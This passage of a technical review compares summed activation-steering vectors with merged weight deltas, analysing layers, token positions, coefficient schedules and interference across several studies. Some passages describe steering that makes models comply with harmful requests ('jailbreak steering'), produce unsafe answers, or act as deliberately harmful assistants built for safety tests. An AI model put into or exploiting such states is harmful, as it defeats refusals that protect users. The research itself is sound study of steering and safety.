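Preference measures which of the two answers the model favours, and utility measures how likely it is to give either. Suppose steering lowers p from 0.03 to 0.018 and q from 0.01 to 0.002. Preference then rises from 1.1 to 2.2, while utility falls from −3.2 to −3.9.

The curves had similar shapes for all three kinds of edit. Preference changed roughly in proportion to the coefficient at first, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions. A coefficient of 1 therefore gives the fine-tuned model, but that model is not necessarily the most coherent point on the curve. But utility may overstate the damage, because it also falls when the model switches to a third answer that is good.

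Xu and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that activations normally stay near a curved surface, and that the later layers process activations less well as an edit pushes them away from that surface. Their formulas fit most of the curves with R² above 0.95, but the formula for preference has up to nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence for their explanation.

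They also compared final scores on a test of psychopathic tendencies, where the unedited models scored 50%, which is chance. Steering with a difference of means raised this to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. A steering vector trained on examples of the behaviour reached 97% in both, close to the 99% to 100% of LoRA adapters trained in the same way. A fixed vector was therefore enough for this behaviour, but the difference of means chose a poor one. Trained vectors are also better for measuring interference, because a vector that raises a score by only three points has almost no effect for interference to reduce.

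## Choosing layers and token positions

A weight delta acts wherever its layer runs, so it affects every token of the prompt and the answer. Anyone who uses a steering vector has to choose the layers and the tokens. To include this choice in the update rule, write h(l, i) for the residual stream as it enters layer l at token position i, and let Sₖ be the set of sites chosen for the steering vector vₖ:

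h(l, i) ← h(l, i) + Σₖ αₖ 1[(l, i) ∈ Sₖ] vₖ

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A weight delta has no equivalent term for selecting tokens. An engineer can leave the delta out of a layer, but wherever it is included, it applies to every token unless the engineer swaps the weights partway through the text.

GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so a 20-token prompt has 48 × 20 = 960 places to add a single vector. Users usually choose one layer and a simple rule for token positions, such as "every token" or "the last token". With two vectors, these choices also determine whether both are added to the same residual stream and how often each is applied during generation.

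### Two vectors in different layers

Suppose the user adds v₁ before layer a and v₂ before a later layer b, at the same tokens. Let R(v) be the change in what the layers from a to b − 1 write to the stream when v is present. By layer b, the stream has changed by

v₁ + R(v₁) + v₂

If the user adds both vectors before layer a, the change is

v₁ + v₂ + R(v₁ + v₂)

Both expressions contain v₁ + v₂, because the residual stream carries v₁ forward. Adding the vectors at separate layers keeps v₂ out of the computations before layer b, but every layer from b onwards receives both vectors together. If v₁ is +u and v₂ is −u, adding both before layer a has no effect. Adding +u before layer a and −u before layer b cancels u itself but leaves R(u), the change that u caused in the outputs of the layers from a up to b. If a and b are adjacent, only one layer contributes to R(u).

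Adding vectors at different token positions separates them more thoroughly. A vector added at a name in the prompt and a vector added at the last token are never summed in the same residual stream, so they can interact only through attention, by the cross terms described above.

Another reason to use separate layers, apart from interference, is that the best layer depends on the behaviour. Turner and colleagues found that their love vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, while a vector about conspiracies worked better at layer 23. Putting both in one layer would weaken at least one of them.

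A vector taken from one layer may also fail in another. To produce angry text, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" at layer 20 and added the difference there. When they instead added the difference between the two words' token embeddings at layer 20, the text was hardly angrier than usual. A difference taken before layer 2 worked on only some samples. Part of the reason may be that residual stream vectors are much shorter in the earliest layers.

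### One addition, many later tokens

The original form of activation addition adds the steering vector at only the first few token positions, although this also affects the text that follows. The steering prompts are short, and the method aligns them with the start of the user's prompt. Both steering prompts begin with the same end-of-text token, so the difference at that position is zero. With "Love" and "Hate", the addition therefore directly changes the activations at only the first word or two of "I hate you because". The vector is not added at "because", where the model predicts its first new word.

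The effect reaches later tokens through attention. From the steered layer onwards, the model computes keys and values for the first words from the shifted stream. The token "because" and every token the model writes afterwards attend to those keys and values. Language models normally cache keys and values and reuse them, so a single addition keeps influencing the text until the user clears the cache.

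This influence may fade as the text grows. In the simplified attention head above, the offset is W_V v times the share of attention on steered positions. If a token attends equally to everything before it, two steered positions receive 20% of its attention after 10 tokens and 1% after 200. However, real heads do not spread their attention evenly, and once the model has written words about love, it is more likely to write others.

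Turner and colleagues report that adding the vector at later positions steered more strongly, but that adding it at the last position reliably broke the syntax. They suggest that the model then cannot integrate the addition through attention in the usual way. The size of the vectors may also contribute. With a coefficient of 10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the stream it was added to, and they estimate that about 90% of the normalised stream then came from the vector. A model can probably tolerate losing most of the information at one early word, but not at the position where it predicts the next one.

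### Steering at every step

A steering vector added at every generated token influences the next token in three ways. It directly changes the residual stream at the current position, it changes the keys and values of earlier generated tokens, and it has already affected which tokens were generated. The third effect also occurs in merged models, because their earlier output becomes part of their input.

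Steering's influence through keys and values can grow even if the coefficient stays the same. If a prompt has 50 unsteered tokens and a head attends equally to all earlier tokens, the steered tokens receive 17% of the attention (10/60) when there are 10 of them and 80% when there are 200. The offset from the values therefore rises from 0.17 W_V v to 0.8 W_V v. A weight delta also acts on the prompt, so its influence doesn't build up in this way.

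Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tested whether the coefficient should change during generation. They steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards a language, towards safe or unsafe answers, and towards formal or informal style. They computed a separate vector for each generation step and added it to the output of every attention head in every layer. They compared three schedules: steering at the first step only, a constant coefficient, and one that falls in a straight line to zero:

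αᵢ = α_max (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

Here i is the step and M is the number of steps. With α_max = 4 and M = 41, the coefficient is 4 at the start, 2 at step 21 and 0 at the end.

In one of their examples, the prompt is an English request for two types of desert biome, and the steering is towards Italian. The last column gives the difference from the answer that the model writes after seeing Italian examples, based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

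| Schedule | Coefficient | Answer | Perplexity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 1 | "Due to the arid climate…" | 26.75 |
| Constant | 1 | Correct Italian | 2.57 |
| Constant | 4 | Garbled Italian | 5.09 |
| Falling | 1 | Correct Italian | 2.33 |

With first-step steering, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued as if it had written the English word "due". Steering only the first token was too weak to keep the answer in Italian when the prompt was in English. First-step steering almost never worked across the languages tested. It did well only for safe and formal text, which the model writes by default.

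The perplexity figures reflect more than fluency. A fluent English answer scored far worse than garbled Italian, probably because English is improbable after Italian examples.

The constant and falling schedules both steered well, and the falling one did less damage at the same starting coefficient. Neither suited every property. Language steering with the falling schedule tolerated high coefficients, but even weak steering for formality raised perplexity considerably.

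Scalena and colleagues therefore proposed Dynamic Activation Composition, which adjusts each property's coefficient at every step according to how much its vector changes the next-token probabilities. Once an answer is under way in Italian, for example, the language vector may change little, while the safety vector may still matter. They report strong steering for all the chosen properties with little loss of fluency. The method resembles the gates discussed above in that its coefficients depend on the text so far, but it needs no training.

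*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) still uses a constant steering coefficient within each experiment and lists this as a limitation.

### Activations that an earlier vector has shifted

Users normally compute each steering vector from an unsteered model. If they then add v₁ in an early layer and v₂ in a later one, they add v₂ to activations that v₁ has already changed. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, predicted before their experiments that this would reduce the quality of steering. They also expected v₂ to change v₁'s effect on the output.

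The shift matters only under certain conditions. Suppose v₂ is a difference of means, and let s(x) be the change that v₁ causes at the later layer on input x. If the user recomputed v₂ with v₁ switched on, the result would be

v₂ + E[s(x⁺)] − E[s(x⁻)]

Even a large shift cancels out of the difference between the two groups of inputs if it is the same on every input. The old v₂ points in the wrong direction only if v₁ affects the two groups differently. Even if v₂ still points in the right direction, the shift may move the residual stream to a region where later layers respond to v₂ differently, and recomputing v₂ may not fix this.

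In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) attribute failures of combined steering to the shift in activations caused by earlier vectors. They worked with the Big Five personality traits, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each trait, they trained a linear classifier to tell high from low examples by their activations, then used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector. They added each vector at its own layer and at every generated token. They argue that the later classifiers had not been trained on activations shifted by the earlier vectors, so their directions no longer matched the traits.

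They address this by training the vectors one after another. Each new classifier learns from a mixture of unsteered activations and activations that all the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. In the main test, they tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5.

| Steering | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
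|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors trained independently | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Vectors trained in order | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |
| Random layers | 14.79 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 |

The independent vectors nearly tripled perplexity and barely moved the traits. The vectors trained sequentially had much larger effects and did much less damage. The last row comes from a test that used random layers instead of choosing the layer where high and low examples are best separated, as the method normally does. The effects almost disappeared and extraversion moved the wrong way, so sequential training isn't enough if the vectors are in the wrong layers.

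These results do not establish the diagnosis, because sequential training also reduces the overlap between vectors. Hoppe and colleagues found substantial cosines between independently trained vectors, such as those for extraversion and openness, and much smaller ones after sequential training. Sequential training would reduce the overlap even if the layers in between carried v₁ forward unchanged.

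For example, suppose the mean activations for high and low examples of a trait differ by (0.6, 0.8), each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and v₁ is (1, 0). The best linear classifier then points along (0.6, 0.8) and has a cosine of 0.6 with v₁. Adding random multiples of v₁ with variance 9 raises the variance of the first coordinate to 10. The best classifier divides each difference by its variance, so it now points approximately along (0.06, 0.8), and its cosine with v₁ falls to 0.07. It gives little weight to the first coordinate because that coordinate is noisy, even though v₁ shifted both groups in the same way.

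A useful control would project the overlap out of the independently trained vectors and add them at the same layers. If that worked as well as sequential training, overlap would be the simpler explanation. Sequential training also makes it harder to add traits later, because each vector is fitted to the particular vectors before it. Adding a trait at an early layer would expose every later vector to shifts that were not in its training data.

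Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, keep the vectors independent and change their directions instead. They built deliberately harmful assistants for safety tests by steering for up to eight traits, each at its own best layer. Even a single vector with a coefficient of 2 made the text incoherent, and they expected the damage to build up over several layers. They therefore projected each vector, before adding it, onto the main directions in which the model's activations vary over 500 prompts, to remove the parts that push the residual stream outside its normal range. For the final models, they also lowered the coefficients to 1 or 1.5.

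### The same mismatch in merged models

Merged models have this problem too. Fine-tuning fits a late layer's delta to the inputs that the earlier layers of the same model produce. After merging, those earlier layers also contain the other tasks' deltas, so the late layer receives different inputs.

Consider two linear layers with weight matrices M and N, which turn h into NMh. Task 1 changes them by ΔM₁ and ΔN₁, and task 2 by ΔM₂ and ΔN₂. The merged model computes

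(N + ΔN₁ + ΔN₂)(M + ΔM₁ + ΔM₂)h

The expansion contains ΔN₂ΔM₁h and ΔN₁ΔM₂h, which neither fine-tuned model has. For example, suppose M and N are single numbers, both equal to 1, and task 1 adds 0.2 to each while task 2 adds 0.3. The separate models multiply their input by 1.44 and 1.69. Adding their increases of 0.44 and 0.69 to the original 1 gives 2.13, but the merged model multiplies its input by 1.5², or 2.25.

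If the user instead adds v₁ after M and v₂ after N, the result is

N(Mh + v₁) + v₂ = NMh + Nv₁ + v₂

In a purely linear network, the combined effect of steering vectors in different layers has no cross term, so the vectors add up exactly. They can interfere with one another only through the model's nonlinear parts, whereas weight deltas interact even in a linear network. The mismatch is therefore not new or unique to steering.

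Research on merging measures the effect of a merge as representation bias, the difference between the merged model's activations and those of the separately fine-tuned models. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) reports this bias across tasks, merging methods and architectures. It proposes a correction that brings the merged model's representations closer to those of the individual models, and finds that the correction improves existing merging methods. *SurgeryV2* (2024) applies the correction at every layer.

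The improvement after correction is better evidence that the bias matters than the comparison of merging methods in *SurgeryV2*. In that comparison, the bias was smallest for AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients, larger for task arithmetic, and largest for plain weight averaging. Methods with less bias performed better, but the three methods differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused the better performance.

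The corresponding measurement for steering would compare the activations under both vectors with the activations under one. If the user wants both behaviours on the same prompts, much of the difference is intended, as with the disentanglement error. A correction like representation surgery would then remove the second behaviour along with the interference. Sequential training avoids this problem by changing the vectors instead of correcting the activations.

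Merging also has a counterpart to the choice of layers. An engineer can give each delta its own coefficient in each layer:

θₗ = θ₀,ₗ + λ₁,ₗτ₁,ₗ + … + λₙ,ₗτₙ,ₗ

The layer-wise version of AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each task and layer. Setting λ₁,ₗ to zero removes task 1's delta from layer l, just as setting the indicator to zero removes a steering vector from that layer. But each coefficient still applies to every token, so layer-wise merging cannot, for example, strengthen a delta at the start of an answer and weaken it later.

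### One layer or several

Three studies tested where to place steering vectors when combining them, and reached different conclusions. Van der Weij and colleagues favoured putting the vectors in separate layers. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviours: myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later), wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. The model answered questions with two options, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

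They first combined the five vectors into one at layer 15. They tried sums and means, with and without the coefficients that had worked best for each vector alone, and both added and subtracted the result. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly changed, and opposition to immigration tended to change in the wrong direction. Some of the combined vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

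They then put one vector in each of layers 11 to 15. The effects on myopia and wealth-seeking were now similar to those of each vector used alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable, and small coefficients moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had also failed when used alone. With a shared coefficient of 1 or −1, accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

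Much of the improvement from using separate layers could come from a better choice of scale rather than from the placement. The separate-layer setup was tested with 81 values of the shared coefficient, from −2 to 2, while the combined vector was tested at only a few fixed scales. The layers were also adjacent, so the residual stream contained the whole sum by layer 15 in both cases.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found no placement that avoided a loss. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, rhyme and a formal tone. For each vector, they chose the layer (16 or 20) and coefficient that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above, then combined the vectors in pairs. The table gives a language model's scores for expression and coherence, from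 0 to 100, with the change from using one vector alone in brackets.

| Method | Expression, Qwen2.5 7B | Coherence | Expression, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then summed | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Mean with tuned coefficients | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
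| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

They describe the loss as at least 15%, but the figures are points on the scale. The smallest loss was 15.7 points, about 22% of the roughly 72 points that single vectors scored in Llama. Unit-length vectors produced much more coherent text than the other methods, but one trait often dominated. In Qwen at layer 20, for example, the two traits averaged 63.0 and 49.7.

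Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering at different layers amplifies both traits until the text becomes incoherent, while steering at a single layer lets the model balance them. But the methods they compare also differ in strength. They set the coefficient for the mean of unit-length vectors to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, so with two traits, each vector contributes about one average length. The tuned coefficients for the other edits came from a search that started with whole numbers from 1 to 5, so many of those edits were probably stronger.

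Under the same rule, each of n vectors contributes 2/n of the average length, so with four traits each contributes half as much as with two. This explains why coherence under this method rose and expression fell as the number of traits grew. With four traits on the email and summary tasks, most methods no longer produced any net expression of the requested style.

The "different layers" method also separates the vectors less than its name suggests. If two traits had the same best layer, the method moved one vector down by one layer and kept its coefficient. If their best layers differed, those layers were four apart, and the methods in the first and third rows of the table became identical to this one, so the first three rows partly repeat the same experiment.

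Kang and colleagues reached the most favourable conclusion, that simply adding steering vectors works reliably when the layer and strength suit each attribute. They steered for the language of the answer, brevity, and compliance with harmful requests ("jailbreak steering"). They tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion. They scaled each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by its strength.

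They tested each attribute alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best at the earliest of these layers and failed almost completely at the latest, whatever the strength. The other attributes generally did best at the second-earliest. In Llama 8B, language did best at layer 6 with strength 4, while brevity and jailbreak both did best at layer 14 with strength 6.

They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its success on every attribute and the relevance of the answers. This mean is low if any part is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, whereas their ordinary average is 0.7. Steering language and jailbreak together did better on average than written instructions in all four models, while steering language and brevity mostly did worse. Steering all three together did better than instructions in every model, but with more variation between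 languages.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that these results are related to the angles between the vectors. The cosines were close to zero, but slightly positive for language and brevity in late layers, where they expected more trouble. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the jailbreak vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosines with the jailbreak vector.

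The experiment does not show that separate layers were necessary, because it never tested the language and jailbreak vectors in the same layer. In the three-attribute test, the brevity and jailbreak vectors did share a layer. Written instructions are also an easy baseline to beat for jailbreaking, since the models often refused, so beating them does not show that each vector kept its full effect.

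### What could reconcile the results

The three designs differ in more than placement:

| | Van der Weij and colleagues | Subbiah and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Five attitudes | Writing styles, up to four at once | Language, brevity, jailbreak |
| Distance between separate layers | 1 | 1 or 4 | 8 to 20 |
| Output | One answer token | Emails, summaries and short answers | Up to 64 or 512 tokens |
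| Baseline | Each vector alone | Each vector alone | Written instructions |

The choice of strength probably explains much of this. Subbiah and colleagues raised each coefficient as far as a fixed coherence limit allowed, so a pair of vectors could easily exceed that limit wherever the vectors were added. Kang and colleagues chose strengths using a score that included relevance, which discourages settings close to breakdown. Neither study retuned the individual strengths for each combination.

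The results also depend on which attributes are combined. A model can comply with a harmful request and answer in German without conflict, but two writing styles often have to appear in the same sentence, and a short answer leaves little room for rhyme. Some of the loss in the study of writing styles may therefore come from the task itself, in which case it would also appear if a person tried to follow both instructions.

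Adding the two vectors further apart could also help. A language vector added at layer 6 has eight layers to take effect before the jailbreak vector is added at layer 14, whereas it would have only one if the layers were adjacent. But with a longer gap, the first vector may also shift the activations that the second depends on more, so a longer gap is not necessarily better.

A pair of vectors that works on multiple-choice questions may still fail in longer text. In the study of five attitudes, which used single-token answers, the vectors acted once, at the last token of the question. When a model writes an email under steering, for each new token it attends to keys and values from earlier tokens that the vectors have already changed, and small errors in the wording become part of the context.

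An experiment to isolate the effect of placement would compare adding both vectors at one layer with adding them at two layers, varying the distance between the two and keeping each vector's length the same relative to the residual stream. It would also need to test each vector alone at each of those layers, because an improvement from using separate layers could mean only that one vector had moved to a layer where it works better by itself.

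## Merged weight deltas and summed steering vectors compared

Testing whether merging handles combinations better than steering requires combining the same behaviours both ways. Most experiments that do this merge trained weight deltas but steer with differences of mean activations, so a gap in the scores could come from where the edits act or from how they were obtained.

Kunda and colleagues separate the two by computing steering vectors from LoRA adapters. They compare these activation vectors, which have the same origin as weight deltas, with merged adapters and ordinary steering vectors.

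### From adapters to steering vectors

Let ΔW₁, …, ΔWₙ be adapters for n behaviours. Task arithmetic changes each adapted matrix to

W + s₁ΔW₁ + … + sₙΔWₙ

The hidden state after a layer is then a function h(x, s) of the layer's input x and the coefficients s. First-order steering turns this function into fixed vectors in three steps:

1. For an input x, differentiate h(x, s) with respect to each coefficient sₖ at s = 0. The result, Jₖ(x), is the rate at which the hidden state moves as adapter k starts to switch on.
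2. Average Jₖ(x) over many prompts to get the steering vector vₖ.
3. Steer with h + s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ.

Because these vectors are derived from adapters, they have a natural unit, which most steering vectors lack. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to the adapter at full strength.

If the adapters change only one matrix, and its output goes straight into the residual stream, then Jₖ(x) is ΔWₖx. Its average is the constant part of the weight delta's effect. In general, an adapted layer contains several changed matrices and nonlinear functions, so the derivative only approximates the effect of the weight changes.

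### What the approximation leaves out

The first loss is everything beyond the first derivative. Take the earlier example of two linear layers that both multiply by 1, where task 1 adds 0.2 to each and task 2 adds 0.3. The merged network multiplies its input by

(1 + 0.2s₁ + 0.3s₂)²

With both coefficients at 1, this is 2.25. The derivatives at zero are 0.4 and 0.6, so the first-order version gives 2.0. The two tasks' own squared terms account for 0.04 and 0.09 of the missing 0.25, and the cross term between the tasks accounts for the other 0.12. The cross term is a form of interference in the merged model, so dropping it isn't necessarily harmful. The steering vectors can still interact in later layers.

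Kunda and colleagues bound the length of the missing part r(s) with Taylor's theorem:

‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ ‖s‖² Σᵢ sup ‖Hᵢ‖

Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the hidden state's ith coordinate with respect to s, and the sup is its largest size between 0 and s. ‖s‖² is 1 for one behaviour at full strength and 3 for three, so if the second derivatives are about the same size in both cases, the bound is three times as large for the full combination.

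The second loss comes from averaging over prompts. In the same example, suppose that half the inputs are 1 and half are 3. Task 1's derivative is 0.4 on the first kind and 1.2 on the second, but the fixed vector adds 0.8 to both. The mean squared error is 0.16. For one layer's hidden state, the second bound is

mean of ‖J(x) − A‖² ≤ L²Q²/2

where J(x) contains all the derivatives and A their averages. L is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset, and Q is the fastest rate at which J(x) changes with x. The proof rewrites the left side as half the mean squared difference between pairs of inputs, and no pair can differ by more than LQ. In the example, L is 2 and Q is 0.4, so the bound is 0.32.

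Both bounds are worst-case, and Kunda and colleagues give no measured values for them. The bounds show what makes the approximation inaccurate, but not which of the two losses matters more in a real model.

### Interaction terms in HeRD-Merging

The same paper proposes a merging rule, HeRD-Merging, that should suit first-order steering better. For two behaviours it changes a matrix by

s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + η s₁s₂R

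R is a low-rank correction and η sets its strength. The correction is zero if either coefficient is zero, so it affects only combinations. In the numerical example, a correction of about −0.04 in each layer would lower the merged multiplier from 2.25 to 2.13, the value given by adding the two separate gains. Three behaviours need four corrections, one for each pair and one for all three.

Training has two stages. The first sets every η to 1 and trains the corrections so that the merged model's next-token probabilities match a target. The target is the distribution the model would produce if the adapters' effects on log-probabilities added. For example, if one adapter doubles a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and another triples it to 0.3, computing the target means multiplying 0.1 by 6, combining the changes to every other token's probability in the same way, and then rescaling the results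 to sum to 1. With only two possible tokens, this gives the first token a probability of 0.49.

The second stage freezes the corrections and chooses each η to balance four goals: matching the target, making the hidden state change more linearly with s, making that change more similar across prompts, and keeping the corrections small.

The derivative of s₁s₂R at s = 0 is zero, so the steps above would give the same steering vectors as task arithmetic. Kunda and colleagues avoid this by treating each product of coefficients as a separate coefficient with its own vector. Steering for behaviours 1 and 2 then adds v₁ + v₂ + v₁₂. Three behaviours require seven vectors, and the user has to know in advance which behaviours to combine.

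### Three styles in eight combinations

The experiment uses three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. GPT-5.5 wrote new answers in each style to prompts from UltraChat, a set of conversations. Kunda and colleagues used about 10,000 samples per style to train the adapters and a classifier that detects the style. Each classifier was at least 99.85% accurate on UltraChat's own answers and GPT-5.5's answers held out from training.

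Three styles give eight combinations, including the one with no style. Every model answered 100 test prompts for each combination. A style's adherence is the percentage of answers in which its classifier detected it, averaged over the four combinations that include it. The table shows the average adherence across the three styles.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B | All models |
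|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, task arithmetic | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 78.2 |
| Merged, HeRD | 92.4 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 79.9 |
| Merged, TIES | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
| Steered, from task arithmetic | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Steered, from HeRD | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| Steered, contrastive activation addition | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

The adapter-derived vectors beat contrastive activation addition by an average of 15 points, although both methods acted on a single layer. This suggests that how a vector is obtained matters, but the two kinds of vector also differed in strength. Kunda and colleagues took each baseline's settings from the paper that introduced it. On Mistral, contrastive activation addition produced an answer that began "In the quambleence to Indubmandyly", a sign that the coefficient was too high for that model.

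The adapter-derived vectors' lead over other steering methods also varied by model. The best alternative reached 25.4% on Qwen, but 39.2% on Mistral and 31.3% on Gemma, almost level with the adapter-derived vectors.

Adherence doesn't measure whether a style appears when nobody asked for it, or whether the answer is coherent and correct. Kunda and colleagues give no adherence figures for the unedited models. RE-Control, one of the weakest steering methods they tested, still produced bullet points in 31% to 34% of answers on each model, so some of the bullet-point scores may reflect how the models write without editing.

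TIES did much worse than plain addition, but sign election may not be the reason. After DARE, TIES scored 77.8% and plain addition scored 78.5%. DARE drops 90% of the entries at random, so only about 3% of the parameters keep entries from more than one of the three deltas, by the calculation used above for the decision model. TIES then has almost no conflicts to resolve, and trimming to the top 20% removes nothing, so the result is nearly the plain sum. Without DARE, TIES makes a smaller edit than the plain sum, and with the default settings used here that edit may have been too weak, as it was at low coefficients in the decision-model study.

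### One layer against all layers

The merged models had adapters in every layer and the steered models had a vector in only one, so the gap between 78.2% and 42.6% doesn't measure the loss from replacing weight deltas with fixed vectors. The two sets of results also seem to come from different adapters, since the appendix describes the use of all-layer adapters as a change from the single-layer runs.

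The comparison in the appendix is closer to a fair test. It uses the adapters from the merging experiment and adds a steering vector at every layer. The table shows adherence to each style, with task arithmetic as the merging method throughout.

| Model | Style | Merged | Steered, all layers | Steered, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Analogies | 82.8 | 69.8 | 43.0 |
| | Bullet points | 98.5 | 89.2 | 67.0 |
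| | Archaic language | 87.0 | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| Mistral | Analogies | 77.5 | 0.3 | 17.1 |
| | Bullet points | 91.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| | Archaic language | 61.3 | 33.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemma | Analogies | 62.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | Bullet points | 93.2 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| | Archaic language | 50.0 | 45.0 | 35.1 |

On Qwen, steering at every layer raised the average from 55.4% to 76.4%, 13 points below the merged model. Most of the original gap on Qwen therefore came from steering in too few layers or from the different adapters. On Mistral, the average fell from 40.7% to 32.6%, leaving a gap of 44 points. On Gemma, the average barely changed, and the gap remained about 35 points.

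Kunda and colleagues measured how widely the steering vectors were spread over the layers. If pₗ is layer l's share of the vectors' total squared length, the effective number of layers is 1/Σpₗ². This equals 10 if ten layers have vectors of equal length and the rest have none. It averaged 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. Steering one layer of Gemma therefore leaves out most of the edit, yet steering all its layers hardly helped. For Gemma and Mistral, the approximation is the more likely cause of the remaining gap.

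The approximation can go wrong in more places when it covers every layer. Each vector is an average computed on an unsteered model, but after the first few layers, steering has changed the activations. Merged adapters in later layers respond to this change because each multiplies its weight delta by its current input, whereas the steering vectors are fixed.

### Weak vectors or interference

Kunda and colleagues don't report results for single styles separately from combinations, so the four-condition test described earlier is impossible. However, each average covers four equally weighted conditions, so if the average is a, no single condition can be above 4a or below 4a − 300.

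With steering at every layer, analogies appeared in an average of 0.3% of answers on Mistral and Gemma. The analogy vectors therefore worked in at most about 1% of answers even when used alone. They failed because they were weak, and the other vectors had almost no effect to reduce. In the merged Qwen model, bullet points appeared in an average of 98.5% of answers, which means at least 94% in every combination, so the other two adapters can have interfered with them very little.

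The limits are loose for averages near the middle of the range. On Qwen, single-layer steering for archaic language averaged 56.2%, which could mean about 56% in every condition, or 100% alone and about 42% in combinations.

HeRD gives some indirect evidence that adding a fixed correction vector can improve substantially on summing the individual steering vectors. It applies no corrections to single styles, so its steering vectors there are identical to those from task arithmetic. Any difference in the average must therefore come from the three combinations, where the mean difference is 4/3 as large. For archaic language on Qwen, HeRD raised the average from 56.2% to 77.8%, which implies a mean gain of about 29 points in the combinations.

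That is the best sign of interference in the experiment, but it isn't proof, because the correction may have repaired a loss caused by the other vectors or pushed harder for archaic language than the original vector did. On Gemma, the gain from HeRD was only 0.2 points on average, and analogies on Qwen became slightly rarer.

### Suppressing three traits at once

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, also combined the same behaviours both by merging weight deltas and by summing steering vectors, and their results don't consistently favour merging. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to be evil, to hallucinate or to be sycophantic, then used edits to suppress these traits. The steering vectors were differences between mean activations. For the weight deltas, they trained a copy of the model to show each trait and subtracted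 the resulting change in weights. GPT-4.1 mini rated each trait from 0 to 100, so lower scores are better. GSM8K scores are accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| | One steering vector | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 74.9 to 77.3 |
| | Three steering vectors | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 |
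| | One weight delta | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 75.6 to 76.7 |
| | Three weight deltas | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Qwen | None | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 78.5 |
| | One steering vector | 12.8 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 74.3 to 78.3 |
| | Three steering vectors | 1.2 | 29.2 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| | One weight delta | 24.5 | 33.7 | 10.5 | 76.7 to 79.8 |
| | Three weight deltas | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 74.0 |

In 11 of 12 cases, an edit suppressed its trait better when combined with the other two than when applied alone. The exception was the weight delta against hallucination in Llama. The harm appeared mainly in mathematics. Three weight deltas did more damage than three steering vectors in Llama, but far less in Qwen.

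The size of the combined edit may explain this. Perin and colleagues chose each steering coefficient for a single trait and did not lower it for combinations. They added all three vectors at the same layer, with coefficients totaling 3 in Llama and 5 in Qwen. They also kept the full individual coefficients for the weight deltas, a setting at which the plain sum had failed in the decision-model study.

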